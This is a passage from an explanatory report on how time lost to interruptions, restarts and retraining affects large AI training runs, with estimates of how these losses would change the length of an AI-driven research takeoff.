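Testing several remedies at once saves time only if engineers have extra chips. If they divide the run's own cluster into four, each test runs about a quarter as fast, so four tests take about as long as they would one after another. A company attempting its largest run yet may not have a second cluster of the same size. A smaller model would be quicker to test but might not have the problem.

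#### Mistakes by the debugger

An agent that can stop a run may sometimes do so unnecessarily. If it checked a 90-day run once an hour and wrongly stopped it after 1% of checks, it would make about 22 unnecessary stops. If each stop required a 10-minute restart and 17 minutes of repeated steps, as at Meta, the run would lose nearly 10 hours. In the routine run with the lower estimate of thinking time, this loss would nearly cancel the gain from a debugger that was 3.4 times as fast.

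The agent could limit the damage by saving a checkpoint before stopping, or by repeating one suspicious step first, as Google does. An unnecessary rollback would be worse than an unnecessary restart. At Meta's 20 seconds a step, going back 2,500 steps loses about 14 hours of training, which the agent can't recover by deciding faster.

Faster researchers might also interrupt runs more often, because they would think of more improvements. One ByteDance run had 31 code changes in a month. Ten times as many would take 5.6 hours with ByteDance's quick method, or about 66 hours if engineers rebuilt the whole job each time. A team would accept these stops only if it expected the changes to save more time than the stops took, so they aren't really failures. But quicker thinking could still lower the ETTR even as the model improved faster.

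### Training time and AI takeoff

Some researchers expect an AI takeoff, a period in which AI systems take over AI research and sharply speed up progress. They disagree about how fast a takeoff could be, partly because of the time needed to train each new model.

Forethought argues that retraining would slow this acceleration without stopping it. It starts from an estimate that the efficiency of AI software has to double about five times before the pace of software progress doubles. (Each doubling of efficiency halves the computation needed to train an equally capable model.) The estimate is very uncertain, and the number could be as low as two or higher than ten.

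Because each new model has to be retrained, a laboratory that wants to produce models twice as fast must also finish each training run in half the time. It can do this by using one more doubling of efficiency to train an equally capable model with half the computation, which takes half as long on the same chips, rather than to make the next model more capable. Doubling the pace of progress therefore takes six doublings of efficiency, about 20% more than the five that would be enough without retraining.

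In a more extreme scenario, retraining raises the number of doublings needed from one to two. Retraining therefore slows the fastest takeoffs the most. Forethought adds that retraining could slow progress much more if laboratories can't spread training over their chips well enough to shorten the runs.

Retraining causes a much larger delay in Forethought's spreadsheet models, making the takeoff two to three times as long. The simple argument assumes that laboratories gradually shorten their runs as progress speeds up, but the spreadsheets assume that AI takes over the research suddenly, when progress is already about ten times as fast as today and a run still takes months. On these assumptions, Forethought thinks a takeoff of less than ten months is unlikely. It could still happen if runs had already become much shorter, or if laboratories could improve existing models enough without retraining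 them, for example with better tools or further training.

#### How much interruptions add

The spreadsheets also allow a rough estimate of how much interruptions would lengthen a takeoff. In one version, the takeoff lasts 10 months if the first run takes 30 days and 16 months if it takes 100. If the relationship is linear between those two points, each extra day of training adds about 2.6 days to the takeoff. The 2.8 days that a routine run loses would add about a week to a 16-month takeoff. A run at 90% productive time loses 10 days, which would add nearly a month.

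Better algorithms could make up for these losses fairly quickly. In the spreadsheets, algorithmic efficiency doubles every month. Forethought estimates that this is about ten times today's pace, so efficiency now doubles roughly every ten months. Removing all interruptions from a run that spends 97% of its time training would make it finish 3% sooner. Researchers need about 13 days to find a 3% saving in computation at today's pace, and would need little more than a day at the spreadsheets' pace. For a run that spends 90% of its time training, they would need to find a 10% saving, which would take about 46 days at today's pace and 5 days at the spreadsheets' pace.

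Shortening a run with better algorithms also reduces the time lost to restarts, but shortening it by adding GPUs does not. Take a run of 100 productive days on 32,000 GPUs, with Meta's rate of 9.2 interruptions a day and 10 minutes for each restart. It has about 920 interruptions and loses 6.4 days, not counting repeated steps. If the laboratory doubles the number of GPUs and trains twice as fast, the run needs only 50 productive days but has twice as many interruptions a day, so it still loses 6.4 days. If better algorithms halve the computation instead, the original cluster needs 50 productive days and has half as many interruptions in total, so the run loses 3.2 days.

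Shorter runs don't have fewer launch bugs, because each new model or piece of software can introduce its own. Hugging Face lost seven days to SmolLM3's restart. The same delay would add 7% to a 100-day run and 23% to a 30-day run. A laboratory that trained a new model every month would therefore gain far more from an AI debugger that caught such bugs before launch than from one that shortened routine recoveries.
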